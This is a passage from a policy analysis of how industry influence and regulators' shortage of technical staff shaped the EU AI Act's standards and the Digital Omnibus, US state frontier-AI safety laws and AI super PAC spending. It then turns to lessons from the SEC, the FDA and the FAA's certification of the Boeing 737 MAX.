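The argument held up work on quality management by more than a year. In May 2023 the Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects, to be finished in 2025, but it had not approved any when it answered the Ombudsman. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were delaying on purpose to keep the work at international level. The evidence for this is thin. Companies also need the standards to prove that they comply, and the February 2025 review found more ordinary problems, such as requirements with the wrong level of detail and standards that did not fit together.

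The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that their rules keep working documents internal, but that every draft goes to a public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI, with a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission rejected the suggestion that it apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of those companies' knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban companies, but it doesn't justify hiding whom a consultant represents.

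Karen Yeung, a law professor, and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to take charge of standards on politically disputed subjects by writing "common specifications" itself (University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The AI Act allows this. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It would need far more technical staff to write its own specifications than to review other people's drafts.

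Most of the standards are weak on measurement so far. The accuracy standard, for example, sets no threshold. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said that standards tend to describe a process instead of an outcome, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. He said global companies often prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, warned that a company could follow every prescribed step to detect bias and still sell a biased system.

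### The Digital Omnibus

By autumn 2025, the high-risk rules were less than a year away and companies had no approved standard to follow. In July the heads of leading European companies had called for a two-year pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered data protection. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

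Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with papers from companies and their trade associations. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, counted eight major changes in the comparison and found that seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies. Three of the changes to the AI Act show how much such a match can prove about the companies' influence.

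#### The new start dates

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked for the high-risk rules not to apply until at least 12 months after the standards were published. Another association, CCIA, made a similar request, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act.

The Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that standards or guidance were ready. Uses such as sorting job applications would have had six months from that decision, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices would have had a year. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* noted that businesses would face an uncertain deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) explained. The rules now apply to the first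 group from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to the second from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

The match with industry's request is weak evidence of influence, because officials could see the problem for themselves. Their own review had found gaps in the draft standards nine months before the proposal. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, consultations with businesses, civil society and member states also showed that governments were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had a second motive, since it presented the package as a way to make European business more competitive. Industry made the same argument, but if the Commission believed it, it would have needed little persuading.

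Companies contributed more to the delay through the standards committee than through their lobbying papers. Large companies started a dispute that took up a year, and few people outside those companies had time to write a replacement. The Commission could have filled the gap with its own specifications if it had had enough engineers. I think this is the most plausible way that unequal capacity changed a European AI rule, though late requests and a difficult subject would probably have caused some delay anyway.

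#### The public register

Under the original Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk even if it is used in a high-risk area, such as recruitment. The company must then enter the system in a public database, so that others can see the decision and question it. The Commission proposed to delete this duty. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to abolish registration of AI systems altogether, and Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, had asked for almost exactly the change the Commission proposed.

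Industry's influence is easier to believe here, because late standards did not justify excusing companies from filling in a form. But a wish to reduce paperwork could also explain the proposal. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act".

Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion. The final law still requires these companies to register, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Advocacy groups had campaigned for this outcome. Registration also matters for enforcement, because a regulator can hardly check a company's claim of exemption without knowing that the system exists.

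#### Sensitive data

The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias under narrow conditions. Google and the trade association ITI wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, arguing that companies could not find discrimination without knowing who belonged to which group. The Commission proposed to extend it to other AI systems. The campaigners objected that such corrections often fail and that the change would let companies gather more intimate data. The extension was in the companies' interest but might also reduce discrimination, so the similarity between their request and the Commission's proposal does not show that the rule got worse.

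The comparison as a whole has a similar limitation. It lists requests that resemble the proposals, but a full test would also count those the Commission turned down, such as Meta's request to pause the whole Act and DIGITALEUROPE's request to abolish the register. The campaigners themselves attribute one of the eight changes, on automated decisions under data protection law, mainly to insurers.

#### Was the delay a good rule?

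The Omnibus improved the high-risk rules on one criterion by setting fixed dates that give companies and inspectors time to prepare. Without standards, they would have disagreed about what compliance meant. But people whose job applications or loans depend on these systems must wait up to 16 months longer for protection. It is hard to say whether this delay was proportionate, because the Commission did not comprehensively assess the effects. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the omission and called the estimates of savings one-sided.

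Parliament and the Council also used the Omnibus to ban, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people. Neither they nor the Commission postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office could enforce from August 2026 as planned.

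## Did the gap shape American AI laws?

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the dispute over regulating frontier models has taken place mostly in the states. California, New York and Illinois now have laws for frontier developers. All three states have strong industry lobbies, but their laws differ, so comparing them helps to test how much a gap in expertise matters.

### Congress

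About a decade ago, Travis Moore, a former congressional aide who founded the fellowship programme TechCongress, found fewer than ten people with formal technical training among roughly 3,500 legislative staff. Fellows and new hires have since raised the number. There is no official count, and Moore had an interest in promoting his programme. Few members of Congress have technical training either. Those who do include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence; Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science; and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist. Obernolte and Lieu led a House task force that published 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024.

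No congressional committee specialises in AI. The commerce committees handle much of it, the judiciary committees deal with copyright and liability, and the armed services committees cover military uses. House committees lost about a third of their staff in 1995, the same year Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

Congress often relies on outsiders for knowledge it lacks. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. The heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. In a roadmap published in May 2024, Schumer and three other senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions of safety law to the committees.

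Members of Congress had many ideas for AI laws. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023–24. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. Another bill would have established the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in law. The Senate commerce committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Writing the best-known AI measure to become law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, did not require legislators to know how models are trained. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

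The industry has had no more success in Congress with its own main request, a national law that would override state rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed it alongside Democrats, because it would have overridden their own states' laws. Supporters tried again in the annual defence bill that December and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them.

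A shortage of technical staff probably made it harder for Congress to write a licensing or testing law. But it cannot be the main reason that none passed, because state legislatures have fewer specialists than Congress and three of them legislated anyway.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it and helped with the technical content. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco. This was the kind of help for an ally that Hall and Deardorff describe, but it came from civil society.

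The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

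Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill.

Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024 and got many of them. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is stronger evidence of company influence than most of the European cases provide, because the request was public and the changes followed within weeks. Anthropic had argued for a lighter rule because, it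 said, the state did not yet know enough to prescribe safety practices.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models by size and cost, so it could miss a smaller but equally dangerous model and give the public false confidence. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was reasonable, since computing power is only a rough guide to risk, but amending the threshold could have addressed it. The objection does not explain why he also gave up the audits and the shutdown requirement.

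### The working group and SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that outside experts would advise the state. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill and had co-founded an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, so choosing her did not favour the bill's supporters.

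The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, nevertheless recommended more than the industry had offered. It called for disclosure of safety and security practices, independent assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also warned against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies a law should cover.

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the group's report came out, he added transparency and incident-reporting requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The timing suggests that the panel influenced the outcome. It gave Wiener a list of duties that the governor's own advisers had endorsed, which made a second veto awkward.

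| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
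| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

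Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Outsiders cannot examine these models.

The July version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in early September 2025, in the bill's last weeks. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later and said that its requirements mostly formalised what the leading companies already did. OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law allows something similar for incident reports, if a federal scheme is good enough. Trade associations opposed the bill to the end.

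SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in who makes the difficult judgements. Under SB 1047, a court or an official would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own plan, and the state checks that it exists and that the company follows it. SB 53 is therefore easier for a government with few specialists to enforce. The shortage of specialists probably shaped SB 53, whether or not lobbyists did, although a legislator with plenty of engineers might still have chosen to start with disclosure.

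### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer with a master's degree in computer science, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

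Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. News reports at the time said she had first proposed replacing almost the whole text with that of California's law. The final deal dropped the release ban and cut the largest fines by 90%. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and gained a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result while asking for a federal law.

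The amended act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the causes listed in the act include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control. These dangers are serious and specific, so the act does well on the first criterion for a safety rule. Its fines are a weaker point, since the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

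Illinois went further than either. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) and requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Nothing suggests that Illinois had more technical staff than California, or fewer lobbyists per legislator. But a state that legislates later can copy definitions and thresholds that another legislature has already argued over, and spend its limited time on what to add.

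### Can the states read what they receive?

In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is preparing for fires, floods and earthquakes. The attorney general enforces the law. New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened registration for large developers in November 2026, and the state attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law was due to take effect about six weeks later. Neither state's law sets a minimum number of technical staff.

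The work could be substantial, since a developer's report on one new model can run to well over 100 pages and each large company now releases several models a year. Officials also have to notice what is missing, such as a dangerous ability that the company never tested for. Academics and safety groups can help with the published plans, at no cost to the state, by comparing them with what companies do. They can't do this with confidential reports, and both New York and California exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Secrecy is sensible for a security flaw, but it leaves the state's own staff as the only check on those reports.

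New York has a better way than California to cover the cost, because it can charge large developers for the office's expenses, much as the Department of Financial Services already charges the banks and insurers it supervises. If the office employed ten specialists at $350,000 each, IFP's estimate of the full cost of a senior employee at CAISI, it would spend $3.5 million a year on them, or $500,000 per company if seven companies paid equal shares. Meta spent almost twelve times that share on federal lobbying in a single quarter of 2026. The levy does not depend on yearly state budget negotiations, but the money will help only if the office can find the specialists and pay them enough.

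States could also share the work of reviewing companies' reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state with two engineers could then draw on the work of a state with ten. States might also notice if a company had told them different things.

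### Election money

Companies can also try to change who writes the laws. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs account for most AI-related election spending.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Its launch statement opposed policies that it said would stifle innovation and help China overtake the United States, and Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national politics. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received much of its money from Anthropic. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while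 well-funded groups opposed regulation.

The writer Molly White tracks both networks through federal filings. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, that network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races. The venture capital firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. These four people supplied more than 90% of the money raised. The rival network had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by late October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

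The two sides were therefore much closer in election spending than they are in number of lobbyists. But Public First's resources came largely from another AI company, so its spending is poor evidence of what independent civil society can afford. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave the network's non-profit arm millions of dollars on condition that none of it went on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because the gift lets the non-profit spend its other money on elections.

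Published totals vary because they count different things.

- All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). This is the best figure for federal elections.
- AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors, by the count in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). This measures donations, including money that nobody had spent.
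- Seventeen committees had raised over $237 million but spent only $54 million by 12 June 2026, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), published by a group that campaigns against the big technology companies. Some of the difference is probably Meta's. Two of its committees held $65 million and were dormant in June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

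The networks also publish their own totals, which are harder to check. In April 2026, Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In June, Public First's non-profit parent claimed to have raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Both totals include money raised by non-profits that do not have to disclose their donors.

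#### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores, who wrote a state AI law, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. Their combined spending on the race was 42% of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's network had removed a candidate it disliked, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

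Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In those races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side in close races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, caution that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, so their caution goes against their interest.

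The advertisements are weak evidence of whether voters wanted lighter rules. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Koltai reports that the same network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and a Texas Republican for being a "MAGA warrior".

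Leading the Future's election spending cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, which came eleven months before the network existed. It might have influenced New York's bill, because the network announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Bores, and Hochul was still negotiating over the bill at the time. But Hochul, not Bores, decided what to sign, and there is no direct evidence that the threat changed the text. The money may matter more as a warning to other state legislators, who might decide not to sponsor the next bill after seeing what Bores faced. Those decisions would not appear in any filing.

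### Other explanations

Party conflict explains less than one might expect. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, but a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and prominent Democrats had urged the veto. The sharper disagreement about overriding state laws has been between the federal government and the states. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia then criticised AI super PACs while campaigning for the state senate, and won (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

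Fear of losing to China probably did more than the expertise gap to discourage strict federal rules. It is the usual argument for a single light national standard, and many members of both parties share it, but it was not enough to pass the ban on state laws. It is also hard to separate from industry's influence, since Wei and colleagues' interviewees named it as an example of how companies set the agenda. In California, the more immediate worry was that AI companies might leave the state.

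Experts disagreed honestly about the risks in 2024. Li and Hinton, both eminent computer scientists, reached opposite conclusions about SB 1047. Critics pointed to financial interests on both sides. Li had a company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a firm that tests AI systems and gave up his stake after complaints. Such disagreement can explain a governor's caution, and more state engineers would not have settled it, because nobody could yet measure the risks well.

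Disagreement among the companies best fits the pattern of laws. No state had passed a frontier safety law before a leading developer endorsed one, and Anthropic's support made it harder for other companies to say that SB 53 was unworkable. Companies are also divided internally. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given more than $2 million to the side that favours safety rules by mid-2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

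Disagreement among companies helps explain why the laws passed, but it explains less about why they are mild. Even Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to leave more decisions to developers. The duties that survived in California and New York are mostly things the leading companies were already doing, and the states lacked the staff to argue confidently for more. This fits Dickinson's warning that large technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson's warning that such rules also entrench the largest companies fits less well, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest exception, and it shows that a state can require more without first matching the industry's expertise.

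## What do older regulators show about expertise and pay?

AI laws are too new to show whether a regulator with more experts writes or enforces better rules. Regulators of finance, medicines and aircraft have faced richer and better-informed industries for decades, and the US Congress ran its own office of technical experts for 23 years. Between them, these organisations tried to make up for this disadvantage by raising officials' pay, charging companies for extra staff, letting a company's engineers do some of the regulator's work, and paying for independent advice.

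### Higher pay at the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American stock markets and competes with Wall Street for staff. Private finance pays roughly twice as much as government for similar work, and more than that at the top, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later testified that around 2000, SEC accountants, attorneys and examiners were leaving at almost twice the average government rate. Low pay was the main reason, according to GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2001), but staff also complained of limited chances for promotion.

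In January 2002 a new law let the SEC pay its staff as much as the federal bank regulators, whose salaries were well above the normal civil service scale (Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity* describes the terms). A year later Congress raised the SEC's budget by 39% to $716 million, which paid for the higher salaries and more than 842 new posts.

GAO contacted 531 SEC staff in spring 2004 and found them significantly more satisfied with their pay and flexible hours than staff had been in 2001, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004). But the survey left out everyone the SEC had hired in the previous three years, so it cannot show whether higher pay attracted better recruits. It also did not measure how well staff regulated. Pay was not the only thing that had changed, since the SEC had introduced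 flexible working at about the same time and jobs in finance were scarce after the dot-com crash.

Higher pay did not fill every post at the SEC. In 2004 the agency was still struggling to hire accountants, whom companies also needed because of the new accounting rules that followed the Enron scandal. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006) adds that the agency kept no systematic record of its employees' skills, so it could easily misjudge which skills it lacked. Higher pay did not guarantee a stable workforce either. In 2026 GAO reported that the SEC was again managing the effects of staff departures.

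### Merit pay and promotion

The SEC's pay reform also changed how staff earned a rise. Between 1981 and 2006, nine American financial agencies replaced nearly automatic annual rises with rises that depended on performance. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) compared staff in the same occupation and year at agencies that had just switched and agencies that had not yet switched. Normally about 8% of staff left each year. The switch raised that rate by about 3.4 percentage points, and estimates of the relative increase ranged from 43% to 57% across versions of the analysis.

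Average pay did not change significantly, so the study by Chen and colleagues tests merit pay and provides little evidence about higher pay. Staff who faced merit pay worked on 75% more rulemaking documents, and those who left started their next jobs on salaries 53% higher than those of people who left the comparison agencies. Chen and colleagues think the extra output made people more attractive to private employers. Staff who had taken a large pay cut to join the government, or had joined when other jobs were plentiful, were more likely to stay.

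The evidence on departures is the strongest, because they rose after reforms in many different years and after a separate reform for senior federal executives. The output figures are weaker because they count documents without measuring their quality and cover only the reforms of 2002, 2003 and 2006. The SEC also switched in the same year that Congress ordered it to write many new rules, which could also have affected its output. The private salaries are estimated from job titles, employers and locations, not taken from pay records.

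A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that raising the limit on government pay would keep more federal executives in their jobs than giving more weight to performance pay. In their model, a 1% higher limit cuts departures by 1%, while a 1% increase in the weight of performance pay raises departures by 0.8%.

Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied how promotion affects effort by matching SEC attorneys' pay records to the lawsuits they signed. Attorneys who stood to gain more from promotion filed more cases, including more cases of serious fraud. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of this incentive raised the chance of filing a case in a given year by 11 percentage points, or 16%. Attorneys with more to gain might differ in other ways, so Kalmenovitz also used the SEC's 2002 pay reform, which rounded each salary up to the next step on a new scale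 and gave some attorneys larger rises than others for reasons unrelated to their work. Attorneys who got larger rises had less to gain from promotion, and they filed fewer cases. This test covered only a small group, but it suggests that an agency should leave room for later rises when it increases starting pay.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists who study the revolving door disagree about how the prospect of a job in industry affects an official's work. An SEC lawyer who wants to join a law firm might treat its clients gently to win favour. Or the lawyer might pursue hard cases to show ability, because the firm wants someone who knows how the SEC wins.

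deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of SEC lawyers who had prosecuted misleading company accounts. About 31% of them left for private law firms. To measure strictness, deHaan and colleagues looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal prosecutors joined the case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages in cases that involved damages, and they were no more lenient on the other two measures.

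SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency were the strictest. Compared with a firm at the median for this specialisation, a firm at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But on some measures, lawyers who later joined these firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

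The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. The easiest way for an official to please a future employer would be never to open a case, and the SEC does not publish a list of the companies it investigated but took no action against. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop and might have softened instead, but they found no sign of softening.

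When a financial company hired a former regulator as a senior executive, the company-specific volatility of its share price fell by about 7.5% of its average in the next quarter, according to Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017). They think companies often hire these people to manage risk better, perhaps at their regulator's request. They found little sign of lower fines or lighter regulation in the two years before and after the hire, but could see only public enforcement. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi followed the careers of bank regulators and also concluded that their results fit the hiring of expertise better than an exchange of favours.

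| Study | People studied | Period | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 31,871 staff at ten financial agencies | Reforms of 1981 to 2006 | Whether the extra rules were good |
| Kalmenovitz | 1,914 SEC attorneys | 2002 to 2017 | Cases before the SEC's own judges |
| deHaan and colleagues | 336 SEC lawyers in 284 cases | 1990 to 2007 | Investigations that led to no charges |
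| Shive and Forster | Executives at financial companies who had worked for regulators | 2001 to 2015 | Private warnings and informal leniency |

These results make it hard to justify a general ban on financial regulators moving to industry. All four studies report averages, so they do not rule out favours in individual cases.

### Company fees for drug reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. In the 1980s it had too few reviewers and approvals were slow. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies for each application and spend the money on reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six.

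The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new staff from that of the new deadlines or better applications. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, reports that the share of applications the agency approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Companies may have submitted better applications, or the FDA may have become easier to satisfy.

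The fee a company paid for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to nearly $2.4 million in 2016, and by 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Congress has to renew the scheme every five years, and before each renewal the agency writes a letter listing its commitments in exchange for the fees. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a recent letter promised more than 200 new staff and earlier, more interactive communication with companies, and the industry praised the letter.

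#### The dispute over deadlines

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues studied whether the review deadlines made drugs less safe. They looked at approval times for all new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and found that, after the deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered just before them (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). Drugs from that cluster were more likely to need a severe safety warning later or to leave the market.

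Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA disputed the data and could not reproduce the figures. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told reporters, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," according to CTV News. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted leaving out four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

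Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, so a few disputed dates or warnings can change the comparison a lot. The two sides also disagreed about which drugs counted as near the deadline. A senior FDA official said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before it, but only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected figures were approved then.

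Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis in 2012 with similar results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was not statistically significant with better data. Neither side was disinterested; Nardinelli, for example, was an FDA economist.

Deadlines may cause safety problems even when no company pays for them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before holidays, and that drugs approved in these rushes have more harmful side effects. I think the evidence supports using fees to pay for expertise, but it is less reassuring about letting the companies that pay them negotiate how fast the experts must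 work.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft are safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself.

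Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight control software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. Early in the design, MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents that detailed the change. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not.

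The FAA had also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the inspector general, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the process and 79 of 91 by November 2016. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's safety work was adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the delegated work.

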